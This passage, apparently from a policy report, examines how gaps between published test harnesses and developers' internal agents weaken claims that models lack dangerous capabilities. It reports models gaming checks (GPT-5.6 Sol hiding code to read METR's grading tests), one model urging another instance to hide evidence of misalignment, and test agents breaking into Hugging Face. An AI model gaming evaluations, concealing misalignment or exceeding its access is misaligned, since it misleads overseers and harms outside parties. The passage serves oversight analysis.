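Scores seem to vary less between harnesses as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on a software benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For the later Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%.

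This is good evidence against assuming a large gap on ordinary software tasks whenever an evaluator uses a plain harness. It is weaker evidence about internal-only agents, because every harness in these studies was public, and none came with a developer's private tools or a model trained for in-house use. It also doesn't refute the cybersecurity results, where compaction and budget matter more because attacks are long.

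### OpenAI's playbook and the Codex floor

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, advises evaluators to choose a harness according to the claim they want to support.

| Claim | Harness that OpenAI recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a kind of task when testers try to draw out its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, with compaction |
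| One model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | METR's comparisons of task length |
| Safeguards hold against an attack | The setup for the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | A harness that UK AISI made with Codex to reuse one jailbreak across many turns |

A harness that is fair for comparing models may be much too weak to show what any of them can do. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI deliberately used a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the measure it was tracking. AISI states that this setup understates what the models can do, so its scores are not a ceiling.

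A claim that a model lacks a capability belongs in the first row of the table. If the claim is that a model cannot automate AI research, OpenAI's standard therefore calls for a harness as strong as the one its researchers use.

The playbook sets a lower standard than that. OpenAI acknowledges that a custom harness for each task and model would be ideal, but calls this impractical. Custom harnesses may be becoming more practical. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built harnesses for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and raised its average accuracy from 0.488 to 0.763. The gains were uneven, and on tasks without an easy shortcut, the automatic harnesses still did worse than a design based on human ideas.

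OpenAI asks capability evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" for its models, running at least a baseline in Codex instead of testing the model only through a bare interface. This is a sensible precaution, because if an evaluator reports the best score from several harnesses including Codex, the result can't be lower than the Codex score. The baseline also gives different evaluators a common reference point.

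The floor sets a minimum for s(m, h, b), the published score, but provides no information about s(m, H, B), the in-house agent's score. An evaluator who runs Codex would get the same result whether OpenAI had no better harness or a far better one. The floor doesn't fix a budget either, so two evaluators could both comply while one used ten times the budget of the other.

OpenAI has used more elaborate setups in its own tests. It gave GPT-5.5 a "research harness" that could run many lines of investigation in parallel for long periods to look for flaws in widely used software. In the system card, OpenAI doesn't identify this harness as Codex or explain how it coordinates the work. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on maximum elicitation. That guidance could narrow the gap if it described the in-house methods, but the playbook doesn't reproduce it.

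### What METR expected in 2024

In guidelines from March 2024, METR supplied some basic agents but wrote that "we expect labs to have significantly better agents". It expected those agents to be better at browsing the web, using images and handling long contexts, and to use more computation to choose each action.

METR proposed estimating what a model could do with moderate further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work. Testers would improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, run it on separate test tasks and sort the failures. A "spurious" failure had an easy general fix, as when a bug cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds. Testers were to fix these or count the run as a success. A "real" failure had no obvious fix, and it counted against the model if good-faith efforts on the practice tasks had not removed it. If a fix helped on one kind of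 task but hurt on another, testers could either patch the failure or improve the agent on the practice tasks and accept the remaining failures. METR described its advice as informed guesswork that it had not yet fully tried out.

METR gave difficulty compressing a long task's history to fit the context window as one example of a real failure. Two years later, OpenAI was treating the lack of this compression, called compaction, as a defect in the test. METR had allowed for this by noting that a real failure might come from missing tooling that would take a lot of work to build. Developers have the staff to build it, but outside evaluators may never see the result.

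The guidelines also called for evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. An outsider could honestly declare this even if the developer used such a method every day. In a 2026 comparison, METR found no sign that Claude Code or Codex was significantly better than its own harnesses, but it could run the comparison only because Anthropic and OpenAI make both available to outsiders.

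## Whether a stronger internal agent undermines a published test result

Suppose that a model fails a published dangerous-capability test while the developer's staff run the same model in a better harness. The case against relying on the published score has four premises:

1. The developer has an internal agent with a stronger harness, or a larger budget, than the published test used.
2. That strength carries over to the dangerous tasks.
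3. The threat involves someone or something that could use such a harness.
4. The harness gap is large enough to take the score over the threshold.

If all four are true, the published score does not support the inability claim. A developer can defend the score by showing that any one of them is false.

How much a critic has to show also depends on how the developer words the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a very broad claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". A single harness that made the model dangerous would refute that claim, no matter who had the harness.

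Developers usually limit their claims, but they don't always make the limits clear. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. They couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the argument was the language model alone or the model with its harness, including long-term memory and tools. If it was the language model alone, Google DeepMind could add a powerful private harness without contradicting its claim, but the claim would offer little assurance about the agent staff actually run.

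### Whether the test already used the best harness

A developer's test team may already use the best harness in the company. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for tests with "the best presently-available scaffolds", the highest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The policy also applies to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. A developer that followed these rules strictly would have no gap between its test harness and its best internal one on the day of the test, and it would test again if its staff later built a much better agent.

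However, the rules may not cover every stronger internal agent. OpenAI says this testing is meant to approximate what people trying to misuse the model could get out of it, so "available" could mean available to attackers, which would exclude private tools. OpenAI also decides for itself whether an internal agent is a substantial enough advance to need a new test.

One of the AI self-improvement tests in the Astra system card shows that a company can have a stronger harness than the one behind a published score. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine learning problems, OpenAI first produced strong solutions with a "test-time compute harness", which uses extra computation to find good answers. It then ranked solutions produced without that harness against them. This is a sensible way to set a standard for comparison, but it means that the published result isn't the best OpenAI could get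 on those problems. It doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers use the stronger harness in their daily work.

In other cases the test team's harness may well be the best one. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it is. Kwon and Casper point out that even governments cannot reliably determine which systems a company runs in-house or what those systems can do.

### Whether the extra strength carries over

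In-house tools may help only with the company's own code. For example, a tool that searches OpenAI's training logs would not help someone attack a water utility.

But some parts of a harness are useful for almost any long task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model available only to vetted users, describes a biology task in which the model had to predict a measured property of RNA sequences and then design new sequences that would score highly on it. In the basic version, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In the other, it had 24 hours, two million tokens, and graded reports on eight earlier attempts by an older model. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. Anthropic raised the time and token budget and added the reports at the same time, so the result doesn't show which helped. Still, neither is specific to software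 engineering, and an internal research agent could easily have both a large budget and a memory of past attempts.

The same system card suggests a limit to this. Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas in biology, judged strategy poorly and sometimes misreported the conclusions of published papers. Anthropic found that better harnesses and prompts partly fixed its weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. This is good evidence against assuming that a much better coding agent is also a much better weapons designer.

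The objection fails completely for automated AI research, where the company's own code is part of the task.

### Matching the test to the adversary

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a way to decide how strong a test has to be. A developer usually can't test with the real attacker, so it uses a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. If the stand-in can't do the damage, the real attacker shouldn't be able to either.

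When the real adversary is human, the comparison is between the testers' labor and skills and the adversary's. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, and the contractors are probably both more numerous and more skilled. If someone publishes a better harness, both groups can use it, so the contractors keep their advantage. When the adversary is the model itself, the developer needs a stand-in that behaves as badly as the model plausibly might. For instance, the developer could train a copy of the model not to underperform on purpose.

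An adversary's harness is part of what makes it dangerous, so the stand-in for that adversary in a test needs a harness at least as good. A test that is strong enough for a lone terrorist can therefore be much too weak for an agent inside the company, which may have a better harness.

### Threats from inside the company

With automated AI research, the internal agent is itself the system that might be dangerous. OpenAI sets its High threshold for self-improvement at an impact equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up progress. Both companies define the danger by what happens inside the company, with its internal tools. A low score in a plainer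 harness is therefore weak evidence that a model falls below these thresholds, even if no outsider could ever obtain the stronger internal harness.

The danger can also arise before a system card exists. According to the updated text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 internally before releasing them.

Anthropic largely avoids the problem of a harness gap by judging its internal agents directly. It did not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Its main evidence was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic also has a test, CoBench, in which a model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents and has to find the causes of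 real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

Evidence from staff's daily work necessarily reflects the harness they use. But outsiders have to trust the judgement of the developer's employees, and Anthropic has redacted many of its measures of research acceleration from the public version of its risk report. CoBench can also fail to bring out a model's full capability. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on it, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations than it could have with the same token budget.

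An agent sabotaging its developer from within would also be working inside the internal harness, using the tools and access that staff had given it. Anthropic considers this threat applicable to Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind argued in its safety case that an AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm in this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later analysis that builds on that case, lists objections to it. One objection, rated high and still open, is that harnesses, tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked.

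A harness can also make sabotage easier without making the agent any stealthier. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because the people responsible had privileged access and the ordinary controls failed. The accidents suggest that an agent allowed to change important systems could cause severe harm with less stealth than Google DeepMind assumed, though they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would get past the same controls. Wider permissions would then reduce the stealth an agent needs, and the inability claim could fail without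 any rise in the agent's score.

### Misuse by outsiders

Outside hackers don't have the developer's private harness, so a test of cyber misuse doesn't always need to use it. Astra's browser attack succeeded with the standard Codex harness, so a private one could not have made the conclusion worse.

A private harness matters more when the model fails, because attackers might steal the harness or build something similar. A harness is ordinary software, so a former employee might be able to recreate its main features from memory. Redwood Research recommends that developers repeat their tests as harnesses improve, but this protects against misuse only while the AI software stays secure on their servers. After a theft, the developer could no longer watch for dangerous improvements or respond to them.

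*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist of objections to cyber inability arguments, one of which is that a sophisticated attacker might have undisclosed AI tools. A state's hacking agency could employ engineers as good as the developer's, so the developer's internal harness is a reasonable guide to what the agency might have. But the harness would greatly overstate what a teenager with a subscription could do.

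Some cyber harm doesn't involve an outside attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorized actions by the model as a separate danger from misuse, one that also exists during internal development. OpenAI has already had such an incident, in which agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. For this danger, the relevant harness is the one the developer is running, even if it is secret.

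A private coding harness probably matters least for biological misuse by amateurs. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns people with only basic technical training, and OpenAI believes a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles these people face. Developers can also recruit test participants who are clearly more capable than such amateurs. In one exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The best team without a plant disease specialist scored higher on every measure than one of the teams with a specialist. Few amateurs would have that much scientific training or expert help with the model.

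The exercise is much less reassuring about a well-funded weapons program, which could spend months building its own harness. Anthropic has such teams in mind in its threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace one of a few world-leading specialists. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology is to be able to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once someone has connected it to laboratory tools. A test without good tools could not rule out that ability.

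### How large the gap has to be

A stronger internal agent is more likely to undermine a published result when the score is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks and sets the threshold at 50%. The model scores 31% in the published test. The inability claim fails if the internal agent would score at least 19 points higher, a relative gain of 61%. The table compares this with published scores of 10% and 45%.

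| Published score | Gap at which the claim fails | Relative gain | Attempts per task needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 400% | 7 |
| 31% | 19 points | 61% | 2 |
| 45% | 5 points | 11% | 2 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the real numbers would be higher if some tasks were much harder than others. With a published score of 31%, a harness that only tried each task twice could overturn the claim.

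A score of 45% gives the claim very little support, even if the developer has no better harness. With 100 tasks, the score has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone, which is as large as the entire margin.

At 31%, whether the claim holds depends on the harness. It would hold if the gap were 5 points or less, the largest gap consistent with Liu and Han's data in most of their comparisons. It would fail by a wide margin if the gap were 36 points, as on CORE-Bench. An outsider who doesn't know which of these is closer to the internal agent's gap can't decide whether to believe the claim.

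With a test score of 10%, the claim would still hold if the internal agent scored 36 points higher, at 46%. A wide margin is therefore the best defense for a developer that can't or won't describe its internal harness, but it isn't a perfect one, because a new harness once raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points.

Real margins are harder to read. The table shows Astra's results on three tests that OpenAI uses for its Critical threshold in biology.

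| Test | Astra's score | Threshold | Relative gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 | 14% |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 | 67% |

The tests use different scales, so 14% on one and 67% on another are not directly comparable. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it set those for the second and third tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the experts had chosen a lower threshold, the margin would have been narrower even with the same model and harness. A narrow margin doesn't always mean that a model is about to cross the threshold. Astra is newer and generally more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not improve on that model's score of 0.529 on the virus shell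 test.

A wide margin can disappear with the next model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one target in Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 hacking challenges, while Astra succeeded on ten. A developer that relied on a low score to allow for an unknown harness gap would have to check the margin again for every new model.

### Who has to prove what

The evidence about the gap between the internal agent and the one used in the published test is inside the company, so outsiders usually can't measure it. Critics would almost always fail if they had to prove that the gap was large. But developers can't rule out every harness that anyone might ever build, and if they had to, nobody could claim that even a very weak model lacks a dangerous capability.

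The developer should bear most of the burden of showing that its published result still holds. It makes the claim and benefits from the release, and it is the only party that can run the published test in its internal agent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies similar reasoning to the definition of severe harm. Because society has not agreed on one, the paper puts the onus on Google DeepMind to specify what its claim covers. It also notes that such a claim relies on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are working to add because customers want them. It therefore asks the developer to explain what observed behavior would invalidate its safety case. A much higher score in a new internal harness would be an obvious example.

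Critics should still have to name a threat and explain how the adversary would get the harness. This is easy to explain for automated research and in-house sabotage, because the internal agent already runs in the harness. It is much harder to explain for an amateur trying to make a known pathogen. Evidence from elsewhere can also return the burden of proof to the developer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* advises developers to reassess their confidence in a test when similar methods are found to have under-elicited a capability.

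In cybersecurity, OpenAI took precautions before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that level and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not announce that it believed Astra had reached the Critical level until September 1. If it had waited until then to pause the work, staff could have kept using Astra under the weaker rules for more than three weeks. OpenAI was less cautious about AI self-improvement, where it treated scores that it calls lower bounds as evidence that Astra was below the High threshold.

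A developer that can't show that the harness gap is small enough can still argue that its safeguards make the model safe to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from a model with a confirmed dangerous capability. The developer can no longer claim inability, so it has to show that safeguards reduce the risk to about that of a less capable model without safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument from its own safety case and relying on control measures and other safeguards. An unknown harness gap weakens this kind of case less, provided that the developer has tested the safeguards against the agent its staff run.

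## What outsiders can see of tests and internal tooling

An outsider needs two scores to work out a harness gap, s(m, H, B) − s(m, h, b): the published score and the score that the same model would get in the internal agent. How much they can see depends on their access. Anyone can read what a developer publishes, and customers can also run the model. A few evaluators can run it before release under a confidentiality agreement.

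In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide evaluators' access into model access, information about the model, and time to test it. At their lowest access level, evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs but get very little information. At the highest, they can inspect and retrain the network itself and get comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads to false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability that the model has.

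To deal with the harness gap, outsiders need information about a developer's tools more than deep access to its model. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Anyone can download these models and inspect their weights, but the weights don't show what tools DeepSeek's own engineers attach to the model. Deep access would still help in one way, by letting an evaluator train the model to work well in the evaluator's own harness.

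The table shows which terms of the gap an outsider can usually see.

| Access | Published score | Test harness h and budget b | Model m | Internal harness H and budget B | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Yes | For some tests | No | Scattered facts, such as total spending | No |
| Ordinary API access | Yes | For some tests | Yes, with the safeguards customers get | Scattered facts | No |
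| Pre-release access under a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Sometimes in more detail | Yes, sometimes without safeguards | Whatever the developer chooses to share | Only if the developer measures and shares it |

### Published documents

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how much developers disclose about their tests. It compares three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of the time, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. One of STREAM's 28 criteria is that a report describes elicitation in sufficient detail.

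For most tests, two of the three authors independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation. The best-documented tests in the o3 and Claude 4 reports met only about half of the applicable criteria, counting partial credit. The best result for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 out of 19.

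One of their examples shows how a test's set-up can hide an improvement. OpenAI ran a virology test in a multiple-choice format with one right answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, so an expert reader could have suspected the problem. A poor harness could hide an improvement in the same way, but a reader who didn't know which harness was used would have no reason to suspect it.

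The study covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and the reports came out before STREAM existed. System cards from late 2026 describe the harness and budget for some tests, such as Astra's browser attack, but not for others, such as its test on research bugs. In its summary of the Mythos 5.1 results, Anthropic names four cyber benchmarks on which the model did much better than Claude Opus 5. A benchmark's name identifies the tasks, but a reader also needs the harness and budget to reproduce the score.

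In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic lists Claude Code among the settings where it tested the model's behaviour as an agent, including whether the model refuses malicious requests. It ran these tests without the extra safeguards that customers get. To assess automated research, Anthropic relies on internal measures, which it says do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. As with Mythos 5.1, outsiders have to take this judgement on trust, because the summary of the case includes neither the measurements nor a description of the tools.

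Budgets can be unclear even in a simple comparison of two models. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), a personal commentary, examines the benchmark table on Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5. On one science benchmark, the score rose from 29.0% for Opus 5 to 58.7% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it tested at maximum effort (the effort setting controls how long the model thinks), but Maier points out that it doesn't specify the setting for the Opus 5 column. If Opus 5 ran at a lower setting, some of the improvement came from the larger budget. Maier has no evidence that it did, and the simplest reading may be that Anthropic used maximum effort for both, but Anthropic could have settled the question by stating the setting for Opus 5.

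A risk report makes a longer argument than a system card, but its evidence can still be too thin. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

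Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff, because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of its automated tests for them to be informative. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools, so staff in effect had to estimate how much a better harness would add. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether every respondent put the chance at 1% or at 49%.

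Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but METR found that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR also doubted that employees can judge how AI would change their work, and especially that they can judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they had not used for long. This is a serious problem for outsiders because the staff who use the internal agent are best placed to know how strong it is.

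METR saw more than the public did, including the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. This material made METR less worried, but it still needed evidence from outside the company, so it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. Customer experience is strong evidence about what people can do with the harnesses they have, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's private tools, which no customer could have tried. According to its *Updates*, METR reviewed the same part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in November.

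### Ordinary API access

A customer can run the public model with any harness and any budget they can afford. If the developer describes the harness in its published test, the customer can rebuild it and try to reproduce the score. They can then raise the budget to estimate how much of the gap comes from the budget, although they have to guess B.

However, customers don't always get the model they are trying to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the difficulties independent testers had with Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model. Classifiers checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. When they flagged a prompt, Anthropic's system either refused it or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 never received it.

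The classifiers flag nearly the same subjects that dangerous-capability tests cover, so an outsider is least able to test the model where the result matters most. Suppose that Fable 5 could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 could solve 30%, and that the classifiers flag half of the tasks, which are no harder than the rest. If Opus 4.8 handles the flagged tasks, the tester will record a score of 45%. If the system refuses them, the score will be 30%. The tester could easily mistake either result for the effect of a weak harness.

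Testers can make the same mistake in Claude Code, which switches to Opus 4.8 automatically. Claude Code logs each switch as a separate event, so testers who check the log can remove the affected tasks, but they still won't know how Fable 5 would have done on them.

Anthropic also required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. Some evaluators responded by withholding their private test questions, which are valuable because developers can't have trained a model on them. To keep that protection, the evaluators had to leave out some of their best tests.

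Tests of public models can be very informative on subjects that the classifiers don't block. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used public models to study abilities that matter for AI research, and found that these abilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Such a study measures what the model can do with the evaluators' tools, but outsiders still can't see H.

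### Pre-release access under a confidentiality agreement

Among outside evaluators, METR has published the most useful accounts of pre-release testing for this question. It lists 15 reports on models, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. It takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free tokens.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, conducted under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR much more to work with than an ordinary customer would have had. It provided the final model and a "railfree" version through the API, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness and answered METR's questions in writing.

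METR first tested the model on its standard software tasks, using its own ReAct harness, to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model with an eight-hour time horizon might therefore finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The result changed greatly depending on how METR scored these attempts.

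| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model, harness and runs. One reason is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

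METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. METR doesn't say which harness OpenAI used for those scores. They included evidence about the internal agent if OpenAI used the same harness as its researchers, but if it used a plainer one, they had the same limitation as METR's own tests.

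METR's conclusion was probably right anyway. Fully automating AI research is a very demanding standard, so the conclusion could hold even if the harness gap were fairly large. OpenAI's later figures also support it, since in October its agents completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without human help. But METR did not give a view on OpenAI's lower High threshold, and METR's results would be much less reassuring about that threshold.

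The evaluation revealed little about how strong OpenAI's in-house tools were. The setup guide could help METR run Codex properly, but METR published no Codex score to compare with its ReAct results. Even a Codex score would not have shown how much OpenAI's private tools, shared skills and unlimited budgets added to performance.

OpenAI did tell METR about incidents inside the company that its monitoring had caught, including attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, but warned that a future model with fewer incidents might have learned to avoid detection. METR said an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. Measuring s(m, H, B) requires similar access, since the evaluator has to run the internal agent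 or see results from it.

The cheating also makes harnesses harder to compare. METR believes that a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so OpenAI's internal agent might have cheated less on the same tasks. Where it didn't cheat, it might have solved the task honestly or failed it, and METR's data can't show which.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A confidentiality agreement can let an evaluator learn more about the harness gap but limit what it can tell others.

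METR's work with Anthropic shows how evaluators have come to depend on developers for evidence. In early June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

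For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR had good reason to ask for this information, because a developer can reveal things about its internal agent that no outside test could. But an evaluator that relies on the developer's information has fewer independent results to check it against.

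METR (2026) then evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with API access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

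METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Both questions concern work done with Anthropic's tools, computers and staff. METR could use the API to measure how well the model did on a demanding research task, but it could not observe how much more the model would achieve as part of Anthropic's internal agent.

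METR described the evaluation as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic says in the system card that findings from external testing were "consistent with" its own judgement that the model remains far from replacing its researchers. Both statements can be true, but the second does not mean that METR checked the threshold. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

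METR (2026) judged from API tests and some information from Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. For its broader view of automated research at Anthropic, METR was by November referring readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before that assessment was made public.

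### Why a score does not reveal the gap

Suppose again that a model scores 31% on a published test with a threshold of 50%. The internal agent would score 34% on the same tasks at one company and 67% at another. The inability claim holds at the first company and fails at the second, but both publish 31% because neither ran its internal agent on the test.

An outside evaluator could not tell the companies apart by retesting the models. With a perfect copy of the published harness, it would get about 31% for both models, and with a somewhat better harness, it might get 36% for both. The companies differ in H and B, and the evaluator's runs use neither.

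Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a one in four chance that the developer has an internal agent like the second company's. The published score is equally likely whether or not it does, so the reader has no reason to change that estimate. A detailed description of the test harness might justify a change, because a developer that tested with a weak harness has more room for a better one in-house.

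The published score does limit the gap, because no agent can score above 100%. If the score is 31%, the gap is at most 69 points, and if it is 90%, the gap is at most 10 points. But the limit is small only when the score is high, and a developer with a high score can no longer claim that its model lacks the capability.

Outside tests can still disprove a claim that a model falls below a threshold, because one score above it is enough. Repeated failure to reach the threshold is also some evidence for the claim. If ten capable teams built different harnesses and none got above 36%, the internal agent could reach 67% only with an advantage that all ten lacked. That advantage might be a surprising idea, or something ordinary that the teams had no way to get, such as the company's own documents or a version of the model trained on the company's private harness.

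An outsider also cannot infer the gap from a difference between two scores. If the developer reports 31% and an evaluator gets 20%, the evaluator may have used a weaker harness or a smaller budget, run into refusals, received answers from a different model, or scored cheating more strictly. An evaluator with enough information could identify the cause, but that would explain only the difference between two tests, neither of which involved the internal agent.

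An outsider therefore needs evidence that depends on the internal agent itself. OpenAI's figures for completed research tasks qualify, because its staff did the work with H and B. But those tasks are not the ones in its published safety tests, so subtracting a test score of 31% from a 46% completion rate on in-house work would not give a harness gap of 15 points.

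## What the law requires developers to report about internal use

Developers can refuse to answer researchers' questions about their internal agents, but they must make any reports the law requires. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to tell the state about risks from their in-house models. New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with them.

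None of these regimes requires a developer to report the score its internal agent would get on a published safety test. The state laws don't mention harnesses. The EU's Code sets a standard for them, but that standard may not cover every internal agent.

### California's confidential summaries

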